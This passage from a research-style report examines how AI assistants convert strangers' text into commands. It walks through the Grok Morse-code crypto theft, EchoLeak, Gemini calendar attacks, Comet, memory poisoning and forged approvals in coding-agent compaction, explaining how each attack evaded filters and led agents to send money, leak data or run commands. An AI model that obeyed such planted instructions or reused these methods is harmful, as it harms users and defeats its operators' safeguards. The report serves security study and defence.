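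The third disagreement is about the return of the money. 0xDeployer said that 80 per cent of the funds had come back and that Bankr would discuss the rest with the DRB community. CryptoSlate mentions reports that the attacker kept some of the money as an informal bug bounty, a reward for finding a security flaw. According to BeInCrypto, a group called the DRB Task Force instead called the case outright theft, and said that the attacker offered to return 80 per cent only after the community had obtained his personal details.

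Other accounts give different figures for the share of the funds returned. AMBCrypto gives 80 to 88 per cent and notes that official statements had not fully verified the details, while MEXC reports that Grok's wallet got everything back. The figures may differ partly because the attacker took DRB but returned ETH and USDC, a token pegged to the dollar, which makes the percentage depend on the DRB price used.

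BeInCrypto, CryptoSlate and John quote nobody at xAI. John does quote a reply to users from the chatbot, Grok, that AI agents and blockchain tools "still need tighter safeguards", but that reply isn't a company statement.

### Did the Morse code get past a filter?

Several accounts describe the Morse code as a disguise that got a forbidden order past Grok's defences. MEXC states that the message "bypassed the AI safety". *The Grok Morse Code Heist* (Pignati, 2026), a post on the blog of the security company NeuralTrust, is more cautious and suggests that security filters "might have" flagged the same order in plain English.

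None of these accounts offers evidence that such a filter existed. Showing that the Morse code evaded one would require sending the same order in plain English to the same version of Grok and seeing it refuse, and nobody reports having done this. The earlier theft gives some reason to doubt that there was a filter. In March 2025, a user got Grok to pay out 4 ETH, apparently without any encoding. That is weak evidence about May 2026, because xAI may have changed Grok's safeguards since then.

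The attacker may have had other reasons to use Morse code. A translation request gives Grok a reason to repeat the attacker's exact sentence, while Grok might refuse a direct request for money. The encoding also hides the order from people scrolling past. If the attacker had posted the order in plain English and tagged Bankrbot, Bankrbot might have answered that post directly, before Grok replied. These are guesses too, but they fit the known facts as well as the filter theory does.

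A filter on the side of Bankrbot, the program with access to the money, could have read every word, because Grok had already turned the disguised order into plain English. But the order would have looked like any other customer's request to send tokens, and Bankrbot had no record that a stranger had supplied it.

The case shows an attacker's sentence gaining authority when an assistant repeats it, which is one half of the theory of conversion attacks. The other half is that encoding can get an order past a filter that would have stopped the plain version. That may also have happened here, but nobody has established it.

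### Fourteen more wallets

On 19 May 2026, fifteen days after the DRB theft, Bankr announced that an attacker had accessed 14 Bankr wallets. It halted transactions and promised to reimburse all losses. The Merkle's *Bankr Exploit Exposes AI Trading Risks As Platform Confirms Wallet Breach* (2026) puts the loss at $170,000 or more. Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026) reports that some users claimed to have lost as much as $150,000 from a single wallet, and that nobody had confirmed the total.

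Many reports connected this breach to Grok, relying on Yu Xian, the founder of the blockchain security company SlowMist. According to Bitcoinist, he thinks the attacker exploited the trust between Grok and Bankrbot to push through unauthorised transactions. The Merkle gives the same explanation, then describes Morse code and decoded instructions as though they had emptied the 14 wallets too.

The Merkle also reproduces Yu's original post, in Chinese, which is much more tentative. Yu attributes the explanation to Bankrbot's own reply, then comments that the attack seems to have targeted Grok and Bankrbot. Bankrbot, an automated agent that answers questions on X, therefore wrote the claim about a "trust layer between automated agents", and there is no sign that it had investigated anything. Yu told readers where the explanation came from, but the news stories presented it as a security expert's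 finding. Romanchuk and Bondar would recognise this as semantic laundering, although here journalists did what software does in their examples.

Yu's explanation also fits the facts poorly. According to Bankr, whoever controls an X account controls the wallet that belongs to it. A post by Grok could therefore spend from Grok's wallet, but it shouldn't have been able to spend from 14 others. Bankr had also said after the DRB theft that it had put a stronger block on Grok. Yu's explanation requires that this block failed and that Grok somehow gained authority over other people's wallets.

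Stolen keys would be a simpler explanation, because anyone who holds a wallet's private key can move its contents without using a chatbot. One victim, the technology entrepreneur Austen Allred, said he saw no sign that anyone else had logged into his Bankr account, and Bitcoinist took this to suggest that the attacker had obtained the private keys some other way. QuillAudits' *The Quill Sentinel May 2026* (2026), a newsletter from a company that audits blockchain software, lists Bankr among the month's losses to compromised keys but gives no evidence for this.

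Bankr's advice to the victims also suggests stolen keys. BeInCrypto's *Bankr Joins May Hack Wave With 14-Wallets Breached* (2026) reports that Bankr told them to abandon the affected wallets, create new recovery phrases on clean devices and check for malware. Those steps make sense if somebody has stolen keys, but would do little about a chatbot that posts payment orders. They are also standard advice after any wallet breach, so they don't prove that keys were stolen. Bitcoinist and BeInCrypto were both writing while the investigation continued, and neither reports a conclusion from Bankr about the cause.

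The breach of the 14 wallets is therefore poor evidence about conversion attacks, and counting it as a third theft through Grok would be a mistake.

### How far one theft generalises

The DRB theft shows that the pattern can cost people money outside a laboratory, but not how common such thefts are. Public ledgers make cryptocurrency thefts unusually easy to notice, and DRB's active community went looking for the thief. If an accounts department lost the same amount because an assistant translated a fraudulent email, the firm might record the loss as ordinary invoice fraud and never mention the translation.

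Bankr's arrangement was also unusually exposed. Any X user could put text in front of Grok, nobody supervised the wallet, no person had to approve a payment, and Bankrbot could not recall a payment after sending it. Most companies with an AI assistant would have protection against at least one of these weaknesses. Their assistants could still turn a stranger's text into a command in the same way, but the attacker would have more to overcome.

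Because the post is missing, nobody can repeat the attack exactly either. Researchers can't check whether other chatbots would have decoded the message and tagged Bankrbot, or find out which part of the wording mattered.

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) proposes checking an agent's payments against limits its operator registered in advance. If the system records the recipient and the amount, the check gives the same result for the DRB transfer whether the attacker used Morse code, flattery or a plain request. The paper applies the same reasoning to an agent called Lobstar Wilde. A stranger asked it for about $320, and it sent its entire holding of about 52 million tokens, worth $450,000 by its operator's estimate. The reports treated that payment as an error, but a cap on the amount would have caught it too.

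## Demonstrations in which a request for a summary triggers an action

Security researchers have documented their own attacks on products from Microsoft, Google and Perplexity much better than anyone could document the Grok thefts. In these demonstrations the victim makes an ordinary request. They ask an office assistant a question, ask what is on their calendar, or click a button that summarises a web page, and the assistant reads text written by a stranger while preparing its answer.

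An assistant often has the same tools and access to private data whatever the user asks for, so requesting a summary may be less safe than it seems, even though the user only wants something to read.

### EchoLeak: an answer that the browser acted on

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant for office workers. When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches the employee's email, files and chats for relevant passages and bases its answer on them. Aim Labs, a security research group, found that an outsider could make Copilot leak this material by sending the employee one email. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes the attack, which runs as follows:

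1. The attacker sends a long email that contains instructions. They read as though they were meant for the human recipient and never mention AI, so Microsoft's classifiers for prompt injection let the email through.
2. The email repeats the instructions under many headings, such as a guide to onboarding and a guide to leave of absence. When the employee later asks Copilot about one of these topics, Copilot's search is likely to return part of the email.
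3. Copilot follows the instructions. It picks out the most sensitive information it can see and adds it to the end of a web address.
4. Copilot's answer presents this address as the location of an image.
5. The employee's browser tries to load the image, which sends the address, including the secret, to the attacker's server.

The browser is the downstream tool here. If a chat window displays images, the browser loads any image address that appears in the text, even though nobody designed it to carry out commands from Copilot.

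Microsoft had put two obstacles in the way. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, but it recognised only the most common way of writing a link in Markdown, the formatting language that chat windows use. Markdown also lets a writer put a short label in the text and the address further down, and Copilot did not remove links written this way. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz's point about checkers applies here too, because the check and the chat window interpreted the same text differently.

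The other obstacle was a list of sites from which the browser could load images. The attacker's server wasn't on the list, but a Microsoft Teams service was, and it would fetch any address on request, so it passed the secret to the attacker's server. An earlier version of the attack used SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, and worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site.

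Ravia compares Copilot to a Unix program that runs with high privileges on behalf of a user who lacks them, much like Hardy's compiler. The Teams service was a second confused deputy because it used its place on Microsoft's list to benefit a stranger.

Aim Labs calls the attack "zero-click" because the employee doesn't have to open the email or click on anything. The employee does have to ask Copilot a question that makes it retrieve the email, and Ravia doesn't say how often that happened in testing. The question doesn't have to be about the email, so employees could not have protected themselves by being careful about what they asked Copilot to summarise.

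According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft finished the patch in May, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June. Microsoft catalogued the flaw as CVE-2025-32711 and rated it "critical". TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* scores its severity at 9.3 out of 10 and reports that customers did not need to do anything. Ravia adds that Microsoft confirmed the flaw had affected no customers.

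Willison (2025) considers EchoLeak an extended version of an attack that researchers had already found in a dozen products. In the usual version, hostile text makes an assistant put private data into a link, and the data leaks when the user clicks it, but EchoLeak required no click. *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports three similar methods of stealing data through Copilot, together called ReLeak, so the 2025 patch evidently did not end this kind of attack.

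### A calendar entry that waits for a thank-you

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked Gemini, Google's assistant, by sending calendar invitations, emails and shared documents. They list 14 attack scenarios. In one, a person asks Gemini about upcoming meetings and thanks it for the answer, and Gemini then opens the windows of their apartment.

Gemini's main model, the orchestrator, responds to the user and passes tasks to specialised agents for services such as the calendar, email and smart-home devices. Only the orchestrator may start an agent. Each agent's working context is private, and the orchestrator receives only the agent's output. Google intended these rules to stop one agent from triggering another.

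The attacker puts instructions in the title of a meeting invitation. When the user asks about upcoming events, the calendar agent reads the calendar and returns a list that includes the title, so the attacker's text enters the orchestrator's conversation. The instructions make Gemini wait until the user types a common reply, such as "thanks", and then have the smart-home agent open the windows.

The delay lets the attacker bypass Google's rules. The calendar agent can't start the smart-home agent, but it can return text that the orchestrator still has when the user's next message arrives. The action also follows a message from the user, although a user who says "thanks" presumably doesn't expect a window to open.

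This is a delayed conversion, though the delay is short, and the roles are a little unusual. If the calendar agent only copied the meeting's title, it converted the text faithfully, and the attacker hijacked the orchestrator.

The researchers used the same method to switch on a boiler, delete a calendar event, open a website that revealed the user's approximate location, and start a Zoom call that streamed the user's video. In another attack, Gemini put the titles of the user's meetings into a web address and opened it in the phone's browser. The attacks that launched other apps worked only on Android.

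The count of 14 is slightly too high because it includes two attacks that the researchers did not demonstrate. Someone else had already demonstrated the first, which plants disinformation in Gemini's long-term memory, and the paper describes the second, a self-spreading email worm, only as something an attacker could build. The researchers rate 73 per cent of the threats as high to critical risks, but their list puts ten of the 14, or 71 per cent, in that range. They call most of the attacks "very likely", but that rating combines scores for factors such as the equipment, skill and preparation an attacker needs, and does not measure how often the attacks succeed.

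*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a later analysis of the Zoom attack, notes that activation depends on Gemini retrieving the invitation and "isn't guaranteed". The invitation also has to reach the calendar. Google Calendar can add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user responds, so some users' settings would block a stranger's invitation.

The researchers reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. Google responded by asking users to confirm more sensitive actions, handling web addresses more strictly and adding classifiers to detect injected prompts. In its statement, Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks on its live products. Information Security Buzz describes another calendar attack on Gemini, in which instructions in an event's description took effect only when the user asked Gemini a question.

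### The summary button in Comet

Comet is a web browser from the AI company Perplexity, with an assistant that can open pages and act on them for the user. In *Agentic Browser Security* (August 2025), Chaikin and Sahib showed that clicking Comet's summary button could cause a user to lose their Perplexity account. Both work for Brave, which makes a competing browser and was developing a similar assistant. They therefore had a commercial interest in the result, but they published the attack in enough detail for others to check.

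In their demonstration, the user opens a Reddit post and clicks "Summarize the current webpage". One of the comments contains instructions behind a spoiler tag, which hides text until a reader chooses to see it. Comet's assistant reads the comment and follows the instructions:

- It opens the user's Perplexity account page and copies their email address.
- It starts a new login on a variant of Perplexity's web address, which the browser treats as a separate site, and requests a one-time password.
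- It opens Gmail, where the user is already logged in, and reads the password.
- It posts the email address and the password as a reply to the Reddit comment, where the attacker can read them.

Browsers have long had rules to prevent this sort of thing. A script on Reddit, for example, can't read a user's Gmail. These rules did not help because the assistant acted as the user, who is allowed to open both sites.

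Comet fits the pattern of conversion attacks only loosely, because the model that was supposed to write the summary also controlled the browser and followed instructions in the page while reading it. No second program had to act on the summary, so its content hardly mattered. Summarising a page that is already open doesn't require permission to visit Gmail, so withholding that permission would be a fairly simple precaution. Chaikin and Sahib similarly recommend separating ordinary browsing from browsing in which an assistant can act.

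Perplexity had trouble fixing the flaw. Brave reported it on 25 July 2025, and Perplexity made a first fix two days later. The next day, Brave found that the fix was incomplete. By 13 August the flaw appeared to be gone, but after publishing on 20 August, Brave tested again, found that Perplexity still hadn't fully dealt with this kind of attack, and reported it a second time. In *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, Sahib writes that Brave later disclosed several further attacks, and that OpenAI adopted some of its recommendations in the ChatGPT Atlas browser.

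### Two attacks from 2026

The same weakness appeared in Microsoft Word in 2026, although there the user asked Copilot to draft a report rather than summarise one. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Copilot for Word Can Copy Hidden Prompts Into New Documents* (2026) describes an attack by Håkon Måløy, who hid instructions in a document as white text on a white background. Word removes colour and font size before it sends text to the model, and this conversion turned the invisible text into ordinary text.

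When Copilot used the document as a source, it halved every financial figure in the new report. It also copied the hidden instructions into the report, again in white, and mentioned neither change. Måløy then gave Copilot only this report as a source for the next quarter's draft. Copilot halved the figures again and copied the hidden instructions into the draft.

By the second draft, the outsider's document is no longer involved. The instructions are now in a file that the company's own assistant produced, so an employee has good reason to trust it. Santos-Grueiro's labels would prevent this laundering if Word kept a label on the file.

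The attack spreads only when somebody asks Copilot for a new draft and the infected file is among its sources. In one test, Copilot found the file on its own, in a different OneDrive folder from the other sources.

Microsoft confirmed the behaviour in March 2026. It blocked the original wording of the instructions and later moved Copilot to a newer model, GPT-5.5. Måløy said a modified version worked on GPT-5.6 the next day, and that this class of attack still worked when he published on 28 July. The Hacker News found no public security advisory from Microsoft about it. The report mentions no real attacks, and Måløy has not released the full instructions.

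The other case concerns Manus, an AI agent that can connect to a user's Gmail. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports that Salt Labs, a security research group, first sent an email with a hidden prompt, which Manus detected and reported to the user. Salt Labs then tried encoded versions, and one worked. Manus decoded the email's content, ran it as code, and warned the user only afterwards. The code was a harmless test, and the developers have since fixed the flaw.

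This is better evidence that encoding can defeat a safeguard than anything in the Grok case, because Salt Labs had first seen the safeguard catch an unencoded prompt. But the two emails apparently asked for different things, so the encoding may not have been the only reason the encoded one succeeded.

### When a person acts on the summary

A false summary can do harm even if no program reads it. Figueroa (2025), in *Phishing For Gemini*, describes an attack that a researcher submitted to 0din, which pays for reports of flaws in AI systems. The attacker sends an email with hidden text. When the recipient clicks "Summarize this email", Gemini's summary includes a security warning that appears to come from Google. In an example from TechBriefly's *how hackers can weaponize geminis summary feature* (2025), the warning claims that the user's Gmail password has been compromised and gives a support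 phone number.

People have learned to distrust such warnings in emails, but Gemini's summary displays the warning in a part of the screen that belongs to Google. This makes the attacker's message more credible, even though the summary has no technical authority. Google said it was strengthening its defences and had seen no evidence of real attacks.

Permiso, a security company, got a similar result from Copilot, whose email summary displayed a fake Microsoft security alert. eSecurity Planet's *AI Email Summaries Create a New Phishing Attack Surface* describes the Copilot research more cautiously, stating that planted instructions "can sometimes influence" a summary.

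A summary can also mislead without containing anything as conspicuous as a security alert. Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* reports a test by the security company Forcepoint. Gibney built a simple email summariser with an Outlook add-in and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, and sent it two versions of an email about an invoice. They looked nearly identical in Outlook, but one contained 472 characters of invisible text, almost half of the model's input.

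He decided in advance what would count as success and ran each version ten times. All ten summaries of the altered email gave the false amount of €46,200, more than five times the real one, and a false date. None mentioned the real deadline or indicated that the email contained conflicting information. The ten summaries of the clean email were correct on every point he checked.

Success in all ten runs is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Gibney set the model's temperature, which controls how much its output varies, to zero, so the runs were close to repetitions of a single run. He also deliberately left out all the usual protections. He acknowledges these limits and notes that he did not test a shipping product. The test does show how complete the deception can be when the model obeys.

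Forcepoint's follow-up may matter more. 三村 (2026), in *AIメール要約は隠しテキストなしでも偽情報に誘導可能*, reports that the company's researchers ran 60 tests under six conditions and could use a fake email thread to get false amounts and dates into summaries, with no hidden text and no instructions to an AI. Removing invisible text, which Gibney recommends, would not stop this. If the summariser simply reported what the thread said, it faithfully converted a false source, like the supplier's email.

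Criminals have started to try something similar. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* covers research that Barracuda, an email security company, published on 7 October 2026. Barracuda found phishing emails that contained a malicious attachment for the recipient and hidden instructions for the recipient's AI assistant. If the person overlooked the email, the assistant might present it as urgent. In another example, which closely resembles the importing firm's case, an invoice email contained hidden instructions for the assistant to add a priority task to change a supplier's payment details. An employee might then pay the attacker.

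Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. The article describes what the hidden text could make an assistant do but gives no example of an assistant doing it. Steve Wilson, a security specialist quoted by ReversingLabs, sees signs of experiments and of tools for sale in criminal forums, but no evidence that such emails have become a routine, large-scale attack.

### How often such text appears on the web

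In April 2026 two companies published searches of the public web for text of this kind. Google searched Common Crawl, an archive that takes a snapshot of two to three billion pages each month, for typical phrases such as requests to ignore earlier instructions. Gemini then judged the intent of each passage, and people checked the results. The phrase search alone would have been nearly useless, because most of the matches came from articles about prompt injection.

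Many of the remaining passages were pranks, such as instructions to write in a different tone. Others were instructions for AI assistants to recommend a business, stay away from the site, or add helpful context to their summaries. A smaller group were malicious attempts to steal data or delete files, mostly without much skill. Google found 32 per cent more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025 but gives no absolute numbers, so the rise could be from 50 to 66 cases or from 5,000 to 6,600.

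Forcepoint published a smaller collection, Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, which lists ten sites with text aimed at AI systems. HTML comments, which are notes in a page's source code that browsers don't display, appear several times in the list.

| What the text tries to make an AI do | Where it is |
|---|---|
| Send a secret API key | HTML comment |
| Refuse to discuss the page on copyright grounds and write a poem about corn | Hidden element |
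| Open the site's administration page | HTML comment |
| Send the user to the site | Tiny, nearly transparent text |
| Credit the site's author, promote his consulting and repeat the word "cows" | Hidden paragraph in the footer |
| Delete files | Visible text |
| Send $5,000 through PayPal | HTML comment |
| Change its output, using a template that other sites share | Visually hidden paragraph |
| Give a refusal message | HTML comment |
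| Direct payments to a donation link | Page metadata |

Some of these payloads look more like jokes or games, although Sewani considers them weaponised. The text that asks for an API key also mentions a "flag", the term players of security contests use for the secret they have to find. The HTML comment that asks for a refusal is labelled with words that include "AI funnies". Sewani takes this as cover in case somebody inspects the page, but the writer may have just thought it was funny. The PayPal text is harder to see as a joke or game, since it gives an exact amount and the steps for sending it.

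Sewani also suggests that shared templates point to organised tools. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), an academic study by Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, offers a simpler explanation, which is that site owners who want to annoy AI crawlers may just copy the wording from each other. The team searched 1.2 billion addresses in Common Crawl and found such text on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million. Site operators had added about 81 per cent of the instances themselves. Across all the team's sources, 54 templates accounted for 95 per cent of the instances, and the most common one asks the model to return some random numbers.

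Google and Forcepoint both count attempts at prompt injection, but neither reports that any attempt made a user's assistant act. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that neither found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. In Khodayari and colleagues' own summarisation tests, compliance peaked at 8 per cent.

The counts also leave out much of the material used in the demonstrations. Common Crawl contains no private emails or calendar invitations and leaves out most social media, so it would not include the EchoLeak email or the Morse code post to Grok. A search for typical phrases, such as text telling an AI to ignore its instructions, would miss some attacks even if they were published on the open web. EchoLeak's email never mentioned AI, and the importing firm's fraudulent email contains only a request for payment, so neither would match.

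Sewani rates a browser AI that can only summarise as low-risk because it can't send money or delete anything. This rating is reasonable for a user who wants the gist of a news article, but less convincing for an accounts clerk who reads one of Gibney's summaries and pays an invoice at five times its real amount.

### From one success to a success rate

A single successful demonstration proves that a path exists. With EchoLeak, Aim Labs showed that such an attack could get past Microsoft's classifiers, its link removal and its list of allowed image sites in the version of Copilot it tested.

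These demonstrations don't show how often the attacks would work. None of Ravia, Nassi and colleagues, or Chaikin and Sahib reports how many attempts failed. Researchers also have good reason to adjust an attack until it works and then film the successful version. The calendar attack works only if the invitation reaches the calendar, Gemini retrieves it, the orchestrator acts on it and the user types a suitable reply. If each step had an independent 80 per cent chance of success, the whole attack would succeed about 41 per cent of the time. Nobody has published the real figures for these steps.

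A low success rate would not necessarily make the products safe, because an attacker can easily send more emails or invitations. An attack that works on 1 per cent of recipients would work on about 100 people if the attacker sent it to 10,000.

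## Summaries that are stored and obeyed later

An attacker who gets text into an assistant's memory may need to succeed only once, because the assistant can read the same text again in every later session. At the importing firm, the translated payment request stayed in the notes until the month-end run. Many assistants now keep similar notes automatically. They save a summary of each conversation or a list of facts about the user, and later read it as their own notes or as the user's wishes.

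### Writing, storage and retrieval

A delayed conversion needs the assistant to write a note based on a stranger's text, keep it while other work goes on, and then retrieve it and act on it. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks through memory, describes this with two formulas. Let Mₜ be the contents of memory after session t, and let sₜ be the record of that session, including any web pages and emails the assistant read. Then

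Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, sₜ), and cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ).

U is whatever the system does when it saves, such as extracting facts or merging notes. ρ is how it finds notes relevant to a new request xₜ, and cₜ is what it finds. In the benchmark, the attacker adds text once, to something the assistant reads in a single session, and can change nothing else, so the text can affect a later session only through M. In that later session, the user's request and every web page are genuine, but cₜ may contain the attacker's words.

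The attack works only if the assistant saves a false memory about the user, retrieves it and lets it steer later conversations. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) measured all three steps, using false memories planted in documents, web pages and code repositories. GPT-5.5 saved them up to 99.8 per cent of the time and Kimi-K2.6 up to 95 per cent. Assistants used the saved memories less often. *Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026) puts the Pulipaka team's success rate for making an assistant use tools or leak data at 60 to 89 per cent.

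### A web page in a travel assistant's memory

Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much*, from October 2025, describes an attack on a travel chatbot that Royce Lu and Jay Chen built with Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for making AI agents. The chatbot could book trips and read web pages. With memory switched on, Bedrock has a model summarise each session when it ends. It then puts the summary into the system instructions of later sessions, where the developer's standing orders also go. The attack runs as follows:

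1. The attacker persuades the victim to give the chatbot a link to a guide to national parks. The page also contains invisible text.
2. The chatbot answers normally, because the invisible text targets the summariser.
3. When the session ends, the summariser receives the whole conversation between a pair of tags. The invisible text contains fake copies of these tags, so part of the web page seems to lie outside the conversation, among the developer's instructions.
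4. The summariser copies the attacker's instructions into the summary, under an invented heading about validation.
5. Several days later the victim books a trip. The chatbot makes the booking, then puts the details into a web address on the attacker's server and opens it.

This was a hijacked conversion because the summariser followed instructions in the page. Amazon's default template made that a little easier because it required "at least" the user's goals and the assistant's actions, which left room for an invented heading, and included an instruction never to forget any detail. Bedrock then put the result, which included text from a stranger's web page, in the part of the prompt that models are most likely to follow.

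Amazon told Unit 42 that developers can easily mitigate such attacks by turning on Bedrock's protections, in particular a filter called Guardrails. Lu and Chen had left Guardrails off. They accept that Guardrails and another optional check, the pre-processing prompt, can stop this attack, and they don't consider it a vulnerability in Bedrock. The pre-processing prompt examines what the user types, and the victim typed only a request to read a link, so Guardrails would presumably be more likely than the pre-processing prompt to stop the attack.

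Lu and Chen don't report testing the attack with these protections on, or how many attempts it took. Their demonstration shows that a summary can carry a stranger's instructions into a later session when the developer has left the optional filters off.

### How a coding agent loses track of who spoke

Coding agents can run into the same problem within one long task. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and an agent that spends hours reading files and running tests will reach the limit. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that when a conversation passes a set length, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, sends all of it to a model with a fixed request for a summary, then replaces the conversation with that summary. Most popular agents do much the same. This process, called context compaction, exposes users to delayed conversion even if they have never turned on a memory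 feature.

Suppose a project file claims that the developer has already approved an installation command. While the file is in the conversation, a label marks it as tool output. If the summariser then lists the approval among the user's decisions, the agent no longer has the labelled original to check it against.

In *Claude Code Source Leak*, Zhou (2026) inferred from the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that a planted instruction could come out of a summary as user feedback and that the model would then follow it. Anthropic had accidentally published about 512,000 lines of the code. The prompt for compaction, the step that summarises the conversation, tells the model to pay special attention to user feedback, and after compaction Claude Code tells the model to continue without asking the user further questions.

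Zhou, writing for the security company Straiker, reports no test. The leaked prompt also gives some reason for doubt, because it includes an instruction to preserve all user messages "that are not tool results", which requires the model to distinguish tool results from other user messages. Source code can't show how reliably a model does this.

### A test on nine coding agents

Dabirsiaghi tested the idea on nine open-source agents, not including Claude Code. He planted a false approval in text that each agent would read, then ran the agent's own compaction prompt on three models.

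| Agent | How it passes the conversation to the summariser | Summaries that attributed the approval to the user |
|---|---|---|
| pi, opencode, Aider | One long text with speaker labels | 15 of 15 each |
| OpenHands | One long text with speaker labels | 14 of 15 |
| Cline | One long text with speaker labels | 13 of 15 |
| Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Continue | Separate messages, each with a role field | 0 of 15 each |

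The first five agents turn the conversation into a script with a label before each speaker's words. They don't check whether a file already contains such a label, so an attacker can put a line in a file that appears to come from the user. The other four keep the speaker's role in a separate field, which the contents of a file can't change.

The summarisers in the first group converted their input faithfully. They received a line labelled as the user's and recorded it as the user's. The mistake is in ordinary code that runs before the model, and programmers can fix it by altering any labels that appear inside files and web pages.

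The forged label mattered much more than the wording. In a separate experiment with pi's prompt, summaries attributed the approval to the user 87 per cent of the time with the label and 6 per cent without it. This result only weakly supports Zhou's theory, which doesn't depend on a forged label.

A false approval in a summary matters only if the agent acts on it. Dabirsiaghi gave pi's summaries to a simple test agent that could run commands. After a conversation of about 26,000 tokens, the agent ran the attacker's command in all five runs. After about 263,000 tokens, it did so in two of five. Without any approval, it never ran the command. Real approvals from the user produced the same results as false ones at both lengths, so the lower rate in long conversations doesn't mean that the agent detected the forgery.

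He also attacked pi itself, with a scripted user who wanted some failing tests fixed. In the session he describes in most detail, pi fetched a setup guide that contained the forged line, read the 220-line installation script and refused to run it. The user then compacted the conversation. The new summary kept pi's security concerns but added that the user had approved the command. The user typed "ok, what's next?", and two seconds later pi ran the command. In a matching session without the forged line, pi asked for approval first.

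Three of the six sessions with the forged line ended this way, against none of the five matching clean sessions he counted. A sixth clean session ran the command before any compaction, so his statement that the clean sessions never executed it is slightly overstated. If the forged line had no effect, all three cases would still fall among the attacked sessions by chance about one time in eight. The paper is also inconsistent about whether every successful attack left a false approval in the summary. These sessions are good evidence that the attack can work on a real product, but they give little indication of how often it would.

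Other results suggest limits on the attack. When the conversation contained a thorough security review by the agent, the command ran in only one of 40 runs with forged text. Dabirsiaghi explains this by saying that a summariser can compare a claim about a security check with the tool results, but has nothing to check a claim of user approval against. The command ran only with OpenAI models. Claude Opus 5 refused to summarise the planted material in 10 of 18 attempts. A more obviously harmful command, which would have stolen credentials, never ran on any model he tried.

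### "Summarize with AI" buttons

Companies already try to plant notes in assistants' memories to advertise themselves, a practice Microsoft (2026) calls "AI Recommendation Poisoning". Microsoft reviewed web addresses in email traffic over 60 days and reported over 50 prompts that attempted this (the post later says 50), from 31 companies in 14 industries.

The prompts were in links behind buttons with labels such as "Summarize with AI". Clicking a button opened ChatGPT, Copilot or another assistant, and the assistant's website entered text from the link as the user's message. The text contained a request for a summary of the page, followed by an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. That instruction was in the link, so a filter that checked the page for hidden text would miss it. Even an assistant that perfectly separated users' messages from web pages would have treated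 it as the user's request, because it arrived in the user's message.

The summary is mainly bait here, and the important conversion happens when the assistant saves the instruction. The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads* reproduces a screenshot from Microsoft's test with an invented website, ProductivityHub. The assistant's saved note lists the site as the user's preferred source for productivity advice. The assistant had recorded the website's instruction as a fact about the user, who had expressed no such preference.

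The study shows that companies use the technique, but not that it works. Microsoft counted prompts but doesn't report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the instruction or whether any recommendation changed. The study's most alarming example, a finance chief who commits millions to a cloud provider because of a planted note, is hypothetical. Microsoft also says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some behaviour reported earlier in Copilot.

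The number of companies isn't good evidence that the technique works either, because trying it costs almost nothing. Free tools such as CiteMET provide ready-made buttons, advertised as helping a website "build presence in AI memory". Every company in the study was a real business, and one sold security products.

### What changes when the text is stored

Malicious instructions saved in an assistant's notes can still affect it after the attacker has left and the original source is gone. A site's owner can delete a web page that contains planted instructions, and a firm can block the sender of a malicious email, but neither step removes a note that the assistant has already saved.

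The attacker also gets repeated chances. If each later session has an independent probability p of retrieving the note and acting on it, the chance that this happens at least once in n sessions is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a stored instruction has a 5 per cent chance of being obeyed in each session, and sessions are independent, the chance that it is obeyed at least once in 50 sessions is about 92 per cent. Real sessions aren't independent, since a user who never asks about payments may never trigger a note about them, but a low rate per session can still add up to a high risk over many sessions.

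*AI agent security* by Constantin (2026), a round-up of four attacks on AI agents in July 2026, includes one that poisons an agent's memory. Vedomosti's Russian summary of the round-up, *Четыре исследования выявили возможности для взлома ИИ-моделей* (2026), says the attacker emails false instructions, which the assistant saves and uses later. The summary names no paper and gives no success rate, so it adds little to Unit 42's demonstration. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), a paper on the same kind of attack, criticises earlier studies for assuming that the attacker could write directly to the memory or use the victim's account, though an attacker who can send an email needs neither.

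Compaction also removes the text that would expose the forgery. In the attack on pi, only the original tool result showed that the approval came from a web server, and pi's working context no longer contained that result. Summarising again didn't remove the planted claim. Dabirsiaghi ran 54 chains of five compactions each, and whenever the claim was in the first summary, it was still in the fifth.

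Investigators may have more evidence than the agent does. Dabirsiaghi reconstructed the attack from pi's session log, and Bedrock can log every prompt and response. But an investigator must first find the right session, and Bedrock lets developers keep summaries for up to 365 days. By the time anyone notices a strange payment, the firm may have deleted the log showing where the note came from.

Checking each step separately can also miss the attack. In Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*, a researcher describes 2,614 simulated attacks on agents with memory. Some attacks that waited for a trigger, or changed the agent's behaviour gradually, passed checks on individual steps and showed up only in later interactions.

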